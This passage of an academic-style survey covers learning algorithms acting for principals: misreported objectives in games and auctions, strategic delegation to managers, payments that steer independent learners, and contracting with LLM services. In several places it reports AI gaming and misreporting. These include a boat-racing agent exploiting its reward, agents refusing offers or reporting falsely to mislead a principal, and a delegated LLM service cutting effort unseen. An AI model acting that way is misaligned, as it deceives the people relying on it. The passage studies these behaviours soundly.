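| High quality | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Low quality | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Low quality earns the supplier 1 more whatever the buyer does, so it is a *dominant strategy*. When both principals report their objectives truthfully, the supplier's learner settles on low quality, the buyer's learner settles on small orders, and both principals earn 2.

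Now suppose the supplier tells its learner that high quality on a small order is worth 5 instead of 1. The learner starts answering small orders with high quality, which makes large orders more attractive to the buyer's learner. In the long run, quality is high half the time and three quarters of the orders are large. Measured by their true payoffs, the supplier averages 3 and the buyer 2.5.

The buyer can then report to its own learner that a small order of high quality is worth 3.99 instead of 3, so that the learner chooses large orders only when quality is high more than 99 per cent of the time. As both principals push their reports further, their payoffs approach 3 and 4.

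Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant strategy gains from misreporting its payoffs to its learner whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium, provided the range of possible reports is wide enough. The player gains because the false report works like a commitment. If the applicants also acted through a no-regret learner and told it their true payoffs, the lender that could not resist trusting them could earn nearly its Stackelberg value of 2.5 by telling its own learner that catching an inflated income is worth far more than it is.

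In games of opposed interests, such as variants of matching pennies, one principal can again gain by misreporting if the other is truthful. But when both choose their best reports, each earns the same as if both had been truthful.

### Learners that bid in auctions

Advertisers often tell an automated agent what a click is worth to them, and the agent bids for them. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who bids in person can never gain by bidding anything other than the item's true value to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that someone who bids through a learner can gain by telling it a false value.

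Suppose two learners bid using multiplicative weights, with reported values of 1 and 0.5, and neither can bid above its own reported value. The first soon learns to bid more than 0.5 and then wins every auction. The second now earns nothing whatever it bids, so it has no reason to raise its bids to 0.5. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, and in simulations the winner paid about 0.27 on average.

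If an advertiser with a true value of 0.4 reports truthfully, it therefore loses every auction to a rival with a value of 0.5. If it reports 1, it wins them all and earns about 0.13 each time. The item then goes to the advertiser that values it less, and the seller collects 0.27 instead of the 0.4 it would get if people bid truthfully in person. But overstating is risky because the average price rises with the rival's report. It stops being profitable before that report reaches twice the advertiser's true value.

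In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid, so people who bid in person have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. But a principal that bids through a learner does best to tell it the true value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based learners' bids settle into a stable long-run pattern, the one with the higher reported value wins almost every time and pays about the other's value. The advertiser with a value of 0.4 could still win by reporting 1, but it would pay 0.5 and lose 0.1 each time. Reporting a lower value wouldn't reduce the price a winner pays.

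The theorem assumes that the bids settle, which Kolumbus and Nisan observed in simulations but did not prove. It also doesn't cover every no-regret algorithm. For example, if both bidders value the item at 1, they have no regret if their bids are always equal to each other and are 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. The seller then gets 0.46 on average instead of about 1.

The result also does not extend to a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one. In simulations with two equal advertisers, the seller received 31 per cent of the total value when both reported truthfully, but 11 per cent in the equilibrium of the meta-game, where one advertiser exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other understates its own.

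### Managers paid to sell too much

Economists studied false objectives long before firms used learning algorithms. John Vickers published a model in 1985 in which owners gain by giving their managers goals other than profit. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) present similar models.

In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner pays a manager according to

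α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

This equals revenue minus α times the cost, so a manager whose true unit cost is c acts as if the cost were αc. In the example with a cost of 1/2, setting α to 3/4 has the same effect as reporting a cost of 3/8 to a learner. When both owners choose α, the formulas give α = 4/5, which corresponds to a reported cost of 2/5 and a profit of 1/50.

The best distortion is the opposite if firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose each of two firms sells 1 minus its own price plus half the other's price, and a unit costs 0.9. If both managers maximise profit, they charge 1.27 and each firm earns 0.134. By Fershtman and Judd's formula, the owners do best to make their managers act as if a unit cost 0.95. Both managers then charge 1.30 and each firm earns 0.140. Each owner wants a less aggressive manager because the other manager will respond to a higher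 price by raising its own. Sklivas likewise found that distorted goals make competition in quantities fiercer and competition in prices more collusive. A principal therefore needs to know how its rivals will react before it can even decide whether to overstate or understate its costs.

### Do rivals have to see the distortion?

Distorting a manager's goal raises profit only if the rival reacts. In the Cournot example, if the first firm reports 3/8 but its rival keeps producing 1/6, the first firm earns 0.024 instead of 0.028.

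Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, although they add that repeated play would presumably reveal them. In the meta-game, learners don't see other principals' reports. The rival's learner only has to see the resulting output and adjust to it, so a false report works if the principal keeps it in place long enough. But once the rival has cut its output to 1/8, the first firm will be tempted to tell its learner the true cost, which could raise its profit from 0.031 to 0.035 until the rival's learner responded by expanding output again.

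The condition is stricter for managers who meet only once. Katz (1991, *Game-Playing Agents*) argues that a secret contract can't commit the manager if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of paying an agent, and if owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. A rival then has no reason to expect a distorted contract, and an owner gains nothing by secretly writing one. When these conditions fail, as Katz thinks they usually do, terms that an owner included only to share risk or encourage effort may also commit the manager. Fershtman and Kalai (1997, *Unobserved Delegation*) also find cases where secret delegation helps the owner, depending on the kind of delegation, whether the game repeats and how likely the rival is to find out.

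From 2006, a change in American law required listed companies to publish more detail about how they paid their executives. Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, found that large firms in industries resembling Cournot competition responded by adding revenue-based pay for their chief executives. At the same time, firms spent more on production and margins fell. This is what the theory predicts if owners distort incentives only when rivals can see them. However, the evidence is about managers rather than learners, and Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, describe empirical studies of the subject as scarce.

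However, owners may still pay managers for profit alone even when rivals can see the contract. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000) had 72 students play owners and managers over 15 rounds of contracts. Owners chose between paying for profit alone and adding a sales bonus, and everyone in the market saw the choice. In theory both owners should have chosen the bonus, but across three versions of the experiment owners did so only 16 to 27 per cent of the time.

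Their choice made sense given how the managers behaved. When only one manager had a bonus, the theory predicted outputs of 28 for that manager and 16 for the other. With fixed pairs of firms, the averages were about 24 and 23. The managers without a bonus did not cut output as far as predicted, even though this reduced their own earnings, and Huck and colleagues suggest that they disliked earning less than their rivals. A no-regret learner doesn't compare its earnings with a rival's, so a false report may work better against software than it did against students. It could still fail against learners that punish aggressive behaviour, as the Q-learners did in simulated pricing markets.

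### One learner and no rivals

A principal may do better to withhold its true objective from the learner even if nobody reacts to the model. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. If missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers often train the model with 99 times the weight on errors in pneumonia cases. Autor and colleagues found that in two applications it was better to train without the weights and apply them to the finished model's forecasts.

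Their explanation is that training rewards two tasks at once. The model has to learn to tell X-rays apart, and it has to choose a forecast given what it has learned. Suppose it uses logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. With weights w₁ for pneumonia and w₂ for its absence, the forecast that minimises expected loss for a patient whose true probability is q is

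p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₂(1 − q)).

With weights of 99 to 1, the model forecasts 92 per cent for a patient with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and 99 per cent for one with a 50 per cent chance. The weights correctly push the model towards caution, but they also bring the two forecasts close together, so training does little to reward the model for distinguishing the patients.

Weighting can greatly reduce how much a model gains from telling patients apart. Suppose half of the patients have a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia, the other half have a 50 per cent chance, and the model starts by forecasting 30 per cent for everyone. Its expected loss is 0.61. Without weights, it can improve only by telling the groups apart, which lowers the loss by 0.10. Now suppose patients with pneumonia count 99 times as much as those without, and the weights are scaled so that the initial loss is still 0.61. The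 model can then cut its loss to 0.057 by forecasting 98 per cent for everyone. Telling the groups apart lowers it by only a further 0.006.

Autor and colleagues compared the two approaches on chest X-rays, using deep neural networks, and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled images, using transformers. On each dataset, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and trained five models with each approach. The table shows average results on test images. The loss includes the weights, so it measures what weighted training was supposed to minimise. The score counts correct classifications using the same weights, and higher is better.

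| Class with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Score, weights in training | Score, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
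| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training reduced the loss by 7 per cent for pneumonia and 27 per cent for cats. Except for infiltration, the worst of the five runs that did this had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training. Decisions improved much less, and not at all for two of the chest conditions.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the engineers can fix this by training it without weights and then putting each forecast through the formula for p. For a yes-or-no decision, this means treating anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 1 per cent. They can't skip the adjustment, because using the unweighted model's forecasts without it gave clearly worse results than weighted training. Autor and colleagues studied only classification and note that weights could in theory help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

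Sometimes it is better to exaggerate the objective in training than to leave it out. Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving far from an earlier *base model*. The penalty keeps the model's language fluent but also preserves the base model's biases. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. A user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At a moderate penalty, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^reward. If the rewards are the true values, the model gives the neutral response 23 per cent of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the rewards are 0 and 3, it does so 69 per cent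 of the time, and the average rises to 1.69.

Larger rewards would move the model further, but they can produce incoherent answers that happen to score well. Wang and colleagues therefore cap the reward. They prove that the best capped reward gives the maximum to every response worth more to the user than the resulting model's average response, and nothing to those worth less.

### Objectives that nobody can write down in full

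In all these cases the principal knows what it wants and chooses to tell its learner something else. More often, a principal leaves things out because it can't specify everything it cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to a problem in the economics of contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would state the reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts never do, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't verify everything that matters.

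A learner's reward function has similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it scored highly by circling to hit targets without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete reward function would have to score every possible answer to every possible prompt.

A principal can narrow such gaps by finding out more about what it wants. That would not help the firm in the Cournot example, which knows its cost exactly but does better by reporting a different one.

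Yet when an objective omits something the principal values, that can be a reason to distort the rest of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A school that paid teachers by their pupils' test scores would get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car can easily reward it for arriving quickly but not for being considerate to other drivers, so they may need to reward speed less than they value it.

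Incomplete human contracts work because other institutions fill the gaps. If someone pays a mover for every box carried across a room and a vase later stands in the way, the mover walks around it. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover knows that breaking one could mean paying damages or losing future work. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. A fixed rule against breaking things could also be wrong, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require AI systems to consult norms from outside their reward function, as the mover does.

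A deliberately false figure also suits only the situation for which the principal chose it. If the rival in the Cournot example leaves the market, a learner that still uses a unit cost of 3/8 will produce too much and earn 0.059 instead of the 0.063 it would earn with the true cost. If the firm later uses the same learner to decide which orders to accept, it will take one at a price of 0.45 and lose 0.05 on every unit.

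## Can payments make an independent learner serve the principal?

A firm can choose its own learner's objective, but it is often affected by a learner that belongs to someone else. For example, the algorithm that runs a factory may set output without regard to the fishery downstream. The fishery cannot reprogram the algorithm, so it can only offer payments that make some of the factory's choices more attractive. The fishery is then the principal, and the algorithm is an independent learner with its own rewards.

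Suppose the factory's learner chooses each day between fast and clean production. Fast production earns it 0.5 and leaves the fishery with 0.2. Clean production earns it 0.2 and leaves the fishery with 0.9.

| | Learner | Principal | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, no payment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Clean, no payment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Clean, payment of 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Without payments, the learner chooses fast production because the harm to the fishery is an externality. A payment of 0.3 per clean day offsets the learner's loss from producing cleanly, and a slightly larger payment makes clean production its better choice. The fishery is still 0.4 better off.

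The economist Ronald Coase argued that people affected by an externality can reach the efficient outcome by bargaining if property rights are clear and bargaining costs little. The textbook version, the Coase theorem, assumes that both sides know what every action is worth to each of them. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) ask whether the theorem still holds when both sides have to learn these values from experience.

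### Bargaining between learners

Scheid and colleagues first prove that without payments the loss of welfare grows in proportion to time. A no-regret learner soon settles on the action that is best for itself. If the factory has a regret of 100 after 10,000 days, it can have chosen clean production on at most 333 of them, because each clean day adds 0.3 to its regret. Each of the other 9,667 days lowers welfare by 0.4, for a total loss of about 3,867. If the factory learns better, the loss is larger, because with less regret it can choose clean production on even fewer days.

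With payments, the principal's own interest leads to the efficient outcome. Let v(a) be the learner's average reward from action a, and w(a) the principal's before any payment. The smallest payment that makes a as good for the learner as its favourite action is

τ(a) = max v − v(a),

so the principal's net gain from inducing a is

w(a) − τ(a) = [w(a) + v(a)] − max v.

The term in brackets is social welfare, and max v does not depend on a, so the action with the highest net gain for the principal also has the highest welfare. If clean production were worth only 0.4 to the fishery, paying 0.3 for it would leave 0.1, less than the 0.2 the fishery gets without paying. The fishery would therefore not pay, and that choice would also give higher welfare, since welfare would be 0.7 under fast production and 0.6 under clean.

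Who holds the rights affects how the gains are divided, but not the efficient outcome. If the fishery could forbid fast production, the factory would offer at most 0.3 for permission, and the fishery would refuse because it would lose 0.7. The factory would still produce cleanly, as before, and would get 0.2 while the fishery got 0.9.

Social welfare here covers only the two parties to the bargain. A shop could use the same method to pay a rival's pricing algorithm for keeping the rival's prices high. Both sellers could gain at their customers' expense, as with collusion.

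### Searching for the payment

The principal does not know τ(a), and cannot find it out from a single offer, since the learner may still be experimenting. Scheid and colleagues therefore use a binary search in which each offer stands for a long batch of rounds. In the factory example, the search for the clean payment starts with the range from 0 to 1 and goes as follows:

1. Offer 0.5. The learner mostly accepts, so the payment it needs is at most about 0.5.
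2. Offer 0.25. It mostly refuses, so it needs at least about 0.25.
3. Offer 0.375, and then 0.3125. It mostly accepts both.
4. Offer 0.281. It mostly refuses, which leaves a range from about 0.28 to 0.31.

The principal then adds a small margin to its estimate so that the learner clearly prefers the action. Once the principal has a payment for every action, it runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on its own rewards minus the payments.

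Each batch is informative because a wrong response adds to the learner's regret. Suppose the learner needs a payment of at least 0.3, a batch lasts 10,000 rounds, and the learner's regret in it is at most 100. An offer of 0.5 is 0.2 more than the learner needs, so each refusal adds 0.2 to its regret, and it can refuse at most 500 times. An offer of 0.25 is 0.05 too low, so the learner can accept at most 2,000 times. But an offer of 0.3125 is only 0.0125 more than it needs, so it can refuse up to 8,000 times, and the principal may be unable to tell that the offer is high enough. If regret over L rounds is at most √L, finding the payment the learner needs to within 0.01 takes batches of more than 40,000 rounds.

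In general, suppose the learner's regret over L rounds grows like L^κ. If there are T rounds in all, batches last T^α rounds, and the principal wants payments accurate to T^(−β), the test works for large T if

β/α < 1 − κ.

Typical learners have κ = 1/2. For these learners, Scheid and colleagues choose α = 3/4 and β = 1/4, and prove that the welfare lost grows roughly as T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, each batch lasts about 31,600 rounds, payments are accurate to about 0.03 and, ignoring constants, the average loss is 0.03 per round.

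By the formulas in the proof, however, a factory with two actions and a standard learner would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ rounds before the test was sure to work. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a simulation with ten levels of output, the upstream firm preferred a level of 5, while 8 was best for the two firms together. Payments moved its choices towards 8 within 5 million rounds.

### Which learners respond to payments

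The proof requires the learner to have low regret over every stretch of rounds in which the payment for each action stays fixed, not just over the whole game. In each stretch, the learner must do almost as well as if it had always made the best choice given the payments on offer. Scheid and colleagues show that a version of the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, meets this requirement. Ordinary UCB estimates the average reward of each action, adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried, and picks the action with the highest total. The modified version also adds the payment currently on offer, so it responds as soon as the offer changes.

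Many no-regret algorithms fail this condition. Under a free-fall contract, for example, a mean-based contractor's regret grows with every unpaid day of work. The condition therefore protects the learner from such contracts and stops old payments from distorting the principal's search.

A learner can also fail because it explores too little. In Liu and Ratliff (2025), *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, the simplest learner always takes the action whose average reward so far plus any offered payment is highest. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the learner starts with an estimate of 0 for both. The principal first pays the learner to try action 1, and it succeeds. The estimate for action 1 then stays above zero, so if the principal offers only a tiny payment for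 action 2, the learner never tries it. The learner forever earns an average of 0.8 less per round than action 2 would give, and the condition of Scheid and colleagues fails.

The principal can still work with such a learner by steering what it learns. A payment of slightly more than 1 always makes the learner take the action the principal wants, however bad its estimate is. Liu and Ratliff give an algorithm that sometimes pays for poor actions, so that the learner's estimates of them stay accurate and change little from one round to the next. Each offer in the search then needs only one round instead of a batch. After a refusal, the principal repeats the last offer the learner accepted. If the learner now refuses that too, its estimates have changed and the search ends. With a fixed number of actions, the principal's regret grows roughly as √T, compared with T^(3/4) for the batched search.

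If the learner also explores at random, a single refusal may be due to exploration rather than the payment offered. The principal then repeats the search several times and uses the median, and the principal's regret grows as T^(2/3). The learner may explore in any way, but its probability of exploring in round t must fall at least as fast as √(log t / t), up to a constant. If the constant is 1, that is about 3 per cent at round 10,000. A learner that kept exploring in a tenth of all rounds would not meet this condition.

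### Actions with lasting effects

The bandit model assumes that today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options, which is false for a factory if pollution builds up or equipment wears out. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the online Coase theorem to this case with a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Play consists of T episodes of H steps each. At each step the system is in some state s, such as a level of pollution. The principal offers a payment for each action, the learner picks an action a, and the next state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on s and a. One intended application is an insurer that offers discounts to influence what its clients do.

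The principal now has to compensate the learner for everything it gives up in the rest of the episode. Write V\*(s) for the most the learner can expect to earn from state s onwards without payments, and Q\*(s, a) for what it can expect if it takes action a now and does its best afterwards. The smallest sufficient payment for a is then

τ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a).

Suppose the factory runs for one more step after today. If it produces fast today, it can earn 0.1 in that step, because dirty water will have damaged its equipment. If it produces cleanly, it can earn 0.3. Over the two steps, fast production is worth 0.6 to the learner and clean production is worth 0.5. A payment of 0.1 is therefore enough to make up the difference, even though the learner gives up 0.3 today by producing cleanly.

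Three steps show why these payments should work:

1. *The learner's values stay the same.* At the last step, the action the principal wants earns the learner Q\*(s, a) plus V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is V\*(s), and no other action earns more. The state is therefore worth V\*(s) to the learner, just as it was without payments. The same calculation then applies to the step before, and so on back to the start of the episode. At every step the chosen action ties for best, and a small extra payment breaks the tie.
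2. *The payments add up to what the learner gives up.* Let A be what the learner expects to earn from its own rewards if it follows the principal's plan. With the payments it expects V\*(s₀), where s₀ is the first state, so the payments come to V\*(s₀) − A on average.
3. *The principal's net gain is welfare minus a constant.* If the plan brings the principal B before payments, it keeps B − [V\*(s₀) − A], or (A + B) − V\*(s₀). The plan that is best for the principal is therefore the one with the highest welfare.

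In the two-step example, suppose the fishery gets 0.2 or 0.9 on the first day, as before, and nothing on the second. The clean plan has a welfare of 1.4 and leaves the fishery with 0.8 after the payment. The fast plan has a welfare of 0.8 and leaves the fishery with 0.2. Under both plans, welfare exceeds what the fishery is left with by 0.6, which is V\*(s₀).

Because the values are unchanged, the learner also does not need to guess what the principal plans to pay for later. A state is worth V\*(s) to the learner under any plan, so the principal can try one plan after another without disturbing the learner's incentives.

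### The two-phase mechanism

Helou's mechanism follows the same pattern as the search in the bandit model. In the first phase, the principal uses batched binary search to estimate τ(s, a) for every state and action. In the second phase, it subtracts the estimated payments from its own rewards and runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to decide which action to pay for in each state.

Helou's theorem makes four assumptions. The learner's regret over all T episodes is at most proportional to T^κ, with κ below 1. Every state comes up about T^α times in each batch of the search. The exponents satisfy κ < α < 1 and β/α < 1 − κ, where the payments are again accurate to T^(−β). The regret of the principal's own algorithm in the second phase grows as T^γ, with γ below 1. The theorem then states that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the total welfare lost is at most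 of the order of

T^α + T^γ + T^κ.

The three terms stand for the search, the principal's learning and the learner's mistakes. All the exponents are below 1, so the average loss per episode would tend to zero.

### A gap in the proof

The theorem is false under the definition of rationality it uses. Let V(π, τₖ) be what a policy π earns the learner in episode k, including payments. The learner counts as rational if

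Σ [V(π\*, τₖ) − V(πₖ, τₖ)] ≤ C·T^κ,

where πₖ is the policy it used in episode k, C is a constant, and π\* is the policy that would be best for it *without any payments*. A learner that ignores payments and always follows π\* makes every term zero, so it is perfectly rational by this standard. In the factory example, it would choose fast production however much the fishery offered, and lose 0.4 of welfare in every episode.

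Regret should instead be measured against the learner's best response to the payments on offer, as Scheid and colleagues do. They also require low regret in every batch, whereas Helou limits only the total over all T episodes. If the learner is compared with one fixed policy, it could earn more than that policy in some batches, ignore good offers in others, and still have low total regret. The principal would then infer from these refusals that the payment was too low.

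With the stronger condition, the counting argument also works over many steps. A learner's expected shortfall in an episode is the sum of what it loses at each step by not taking the best action. So if an offer is T^(−β) higher than necessary, the learner loses at least that much each time it refuses, and its regret limits how often it can refuse. Helou's proof omits the T^(−β) factor and bounds the number of refusals by the regret itself, as if the learner lost a fixed amount with each one.

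The rate also needs correcting. When κ and γ are 1/2, the formula gives a loss close to √T if the principal chooses α slightly above 1/2. But β would then have to be about 1/4 or less, and payments that are wrong by T^(−1/4) can lead the principal to choose a slightly worse plan in every episode, which adds up to a loss of about T^(3/4). With α = 3/4 and β = 1/4, the corrected terms are all at most T^(3/4), the same rate as in the bandit model.

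Errors in the payments can also interact. If the principal overpays a little in some states, the learner has a reason to steer towards them. Suppose that each estimate is between 0 and 0.02 too high and five steps remain. The learner could then gain up to 0.1 by taking a route along which the principal overpays more, and might refuse an offer that would otherwise have been enough. A principal can prevent this by adding a margin that grows with the number of steps left. (The right payment also depends on how many steps are left, so the principal has to treat the same pollution level on different days of an episode as different states.)

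The assumption that every state comes up often is harder to repair. The learner chooses the actions, and once it settles on a profitable routine, it may never visit most states. The principal would have to pay it to visit them before knowing how large a payment is needed. The search would also need 2,500 batches with 100 states, 5 actions and five batches per state-action pair, but a run of a million episodes allows about 30 at α = 3/4.

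Helou's simulation tests a flat subsidy rather than the mechanism itself. A learner moves along a line towards a goal and can go fast with high pollution, go slowly with less, or take a costly detour that removes some of it. Without payments, it mostly goes fast. When detours are subsidised, it takes more of them early in each episode, average welfare rises and final pollution falls. But the principal does not search for payments or learn anything. The simulation sets the subsidy to match the learner's private cost of a detour, which is the kind of information the mechanism's first phase is supposed to discover. The result therefore supports only the more modest claim that a crude payment can correct an externality when somebody already knows roughly how large the payment should be.

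### Learners that mislead the principal

The principal infers what the learner needs from its refusals, so a learner that looks ahead has a reason to refuse good offers. The factory's owner could also cause such refusals by giving its learner a false objective. Suppose the owner tells it that fast production is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5. The learner then responds correctly to every offer given that figure, and the search ends at a payment of about 0.6. The fishery still gains from clean production, since it keeps 0.3 instead of 0.2. The owner gets 0.8 a day instead of 0.5.

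Welfare is still 1.1 here, and the lie only changes how the two sides split it. But if the owner says that fast production is worth 0.95, the fishery would have to pay 0.75 for a benefit of 0.7. It stops paying, production is fast again, and both sides lose the gains from the bargain.

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) considers an agent that deliberately misleads the principal. In each round the agent has private information, called its type, which it reports truthfully or falsely. It also takes an action that the principal cannot see. The principal observes only the reports and its own rewards, and starts without knowing either side's reward function. The paper's algorithm delays the effect of what the principal learns, so that the agent benefits from a lie only much later. If the agent values each round at 0.9 of the one before, a gain that arrives 100 rounds later is worth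 less than 0.003 per cent of the same gain now. The agent then behaves almost as if only the current round mattered, and its reports become informative.

The principal's regret in this setting grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors, but this result depends on the agent being impatient. A firm that runs an algorithm for years and cares about total profit has little reason to discount the next few thousand rounds, so the delay would have to be correspondingly longer.

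### Mistaken beliefs

Payments can also fail to have their apparent effect if the learner misunderstands its environment. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal that knows how actions lead to outcomes and an agent that acts on a different, possibly wrong model. The principal pays according to what happens next, and looks for the cheapest contract that makes the chosen action look best to the agent.

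Such a contract pays for outcomes that the agent thinks are more likely than they are. Suppose a task costs the agent 0.2 and leads to an ordinary success with probability 0.5 or an outstanding one with probability 0.01. Without effort, there is no success. An agent with correct beliefs will do the work for 0.4 per ordinary success, which is 0.2 on average. If the agent believes that outstanding successes happen a tenth of the time, the principal can instead promise 2 for each of those and nothing else. The agent again expects 0.2, but it gets only 0.02 on average, so it loses an average of 0.18 each time it does the work.

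Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 small, randomly generated environments. When the agent's beliefs were wrong, the principal promised more in total but paid less than when both sides had the same beliefs. The agent received a lower return than it expected, and the principal did better than under shared beliefs. The smallest sufficient payments leave a learner with accurate beliefs exactly as well off as before, but they can leave a learner with mistaken beliefs worse off than if it had never dealt with the principal.

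The principal in that comparison knew exactly what the agent believed. In further experiments, it used the agent's choices over 200 episodes to narrow down 300 candidate models. It identified the right model when that model was among the candidates and each episode had three steps. With only one step per episode, it sometimes settled on a wrong model, because the agent rarely or never visited the states that would have distinguished it from the right one. Small errors in the estimated beliefs could still leave the principal much worse off.

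The agent never revises its beliefs in these experiments. A real learner would eventually notice that the large payments rarely came, so the principal's advantage should shrink as the learner gains experience. The principal also sees every action and knows what each one costs the agent. Yılmaz and colleagues leave to future research both hidden actions and any proof that their learning method works.

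### Paying language models by results

All the searches for the smallest payment depend on seeing what the learner does, but a firm that hands a task to an AI service usually sees only the answer. The service may have used a cheap language model when a better one was available, or stopped early to save computation. If the firm pays by the *token*, the unit of text providers usually bill by, the service has a reason to produce long answers.

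Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a simple alternative in which the agent gets a fixed share of the value of the result. The agent privately chooses a model and a number of tokens x to spend on each question. Accuracy rises with x, but ever more slowly:

accuracy = M(1 − e^(−k(x − b))) for x above b, and 0 otherwise.

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k measures how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it uses before it produces any correct answer. Sreenivas and Larson estimated all three by having each model answer thousands of questions and recording how many tokens each correct answer took.

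On questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model levels off at 50 per cent accuracy and the 3-billion-parameter model at 82 per cent. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1, and a token costs 0.005 with the small model and 0.02 with the large one, as in the experiment. The fitted curves then imply the following results per question.

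| Agent's share | Model it chooses | Tokens | Accuracy | Principal keeps | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Small | 513 | 43% | 37.2 | 3.5 |
| 36% | Small | 691 | 47% | 30.3 | 13.6 |
| 37% | Large | 594 | 71% | 44.5 | 14.2 |

If the principal wanted the small model, it would do best to offer the agent a 14 per cent share. Raising the share above that lowers the principal's payoff until, at about 37 per cent, the agent switches to the large model and the principal's payoff jumps by nearly half. The best contract is the smallest share that makes the large model worthwhile for the agent, just as the best payment to the factory was the smallest that made clean production worthwhile.

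But the principal keeps less when it can't see the agent's choices. If it could see which model the agent used and how many tokens, it could ask for about 800 tokens from the large model, pay the cost of 16 and keep nearly 62. Under the sharing contract it keeps 44.5. Most of the difference goes to the agent as profit, and about 3 is lost because the agent stops too early. In theory, the agent could instead pay the principal a fixed fee in advance and keep the whole value of its work. It would then make the efficient choices, but it would have to be willing to pay before knowing how well it would do.

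Sreenivas and Larson tested whether a learning agent finds the switching point for itself. A bandit algorithm received a random share in each of 2,000 rounds, chose a model and a token limit, and saw how many of 16 questions the model got right. There were 14 combinations of models and question sets, the second set being MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The theory predicted a switch in ten of them. Some of the results were:

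| Models | Questions | Predicted switch | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | MATH | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | MATH | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | MMLU-Pro | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and Gemma 4 E4B | MMLU-Pro | 0.410 | 0.409 |

All ten learned values were within 16 per cent of the prediction. In the other four combinations, one model should always be better for the agent, and the algorithm learned to use it. A second bandit algorithm then took the principal's role on the MATH questions, choosing among 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds, and ended up close to the best contract.

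These results are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. The principal learned only after the agent had finished learning, so neither had to learn while the other was still changing. The agent's algorithm also used a formula taken from the theory, although a simpler version showed similar trends after more training. Sreenivas and Larson set the prices themselves, mostly so that a switch would occur. The questions had known answers, which made it easy to measure what the agent had achieved. Paying an agent a share of the value is much harder when it produces a legal memo or a piece of software whose quality nobody can easily check.

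Language models were less precise when they played the agent. Sreenivas and Larson asked three larger models to choose between the two Llama models, and gave them the prices, the share on offer and the results of the last 20 rounds. All three used the better model more often as the share rose. Two of them also used it too often at low shares, which lowered their profit, and all three used fewer tokens than they should have. A principal that relied on the calculated switching point could overpay for the better model and still get less accurate answers than it expected.

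## What happened when language-model agents traded and competed for people?

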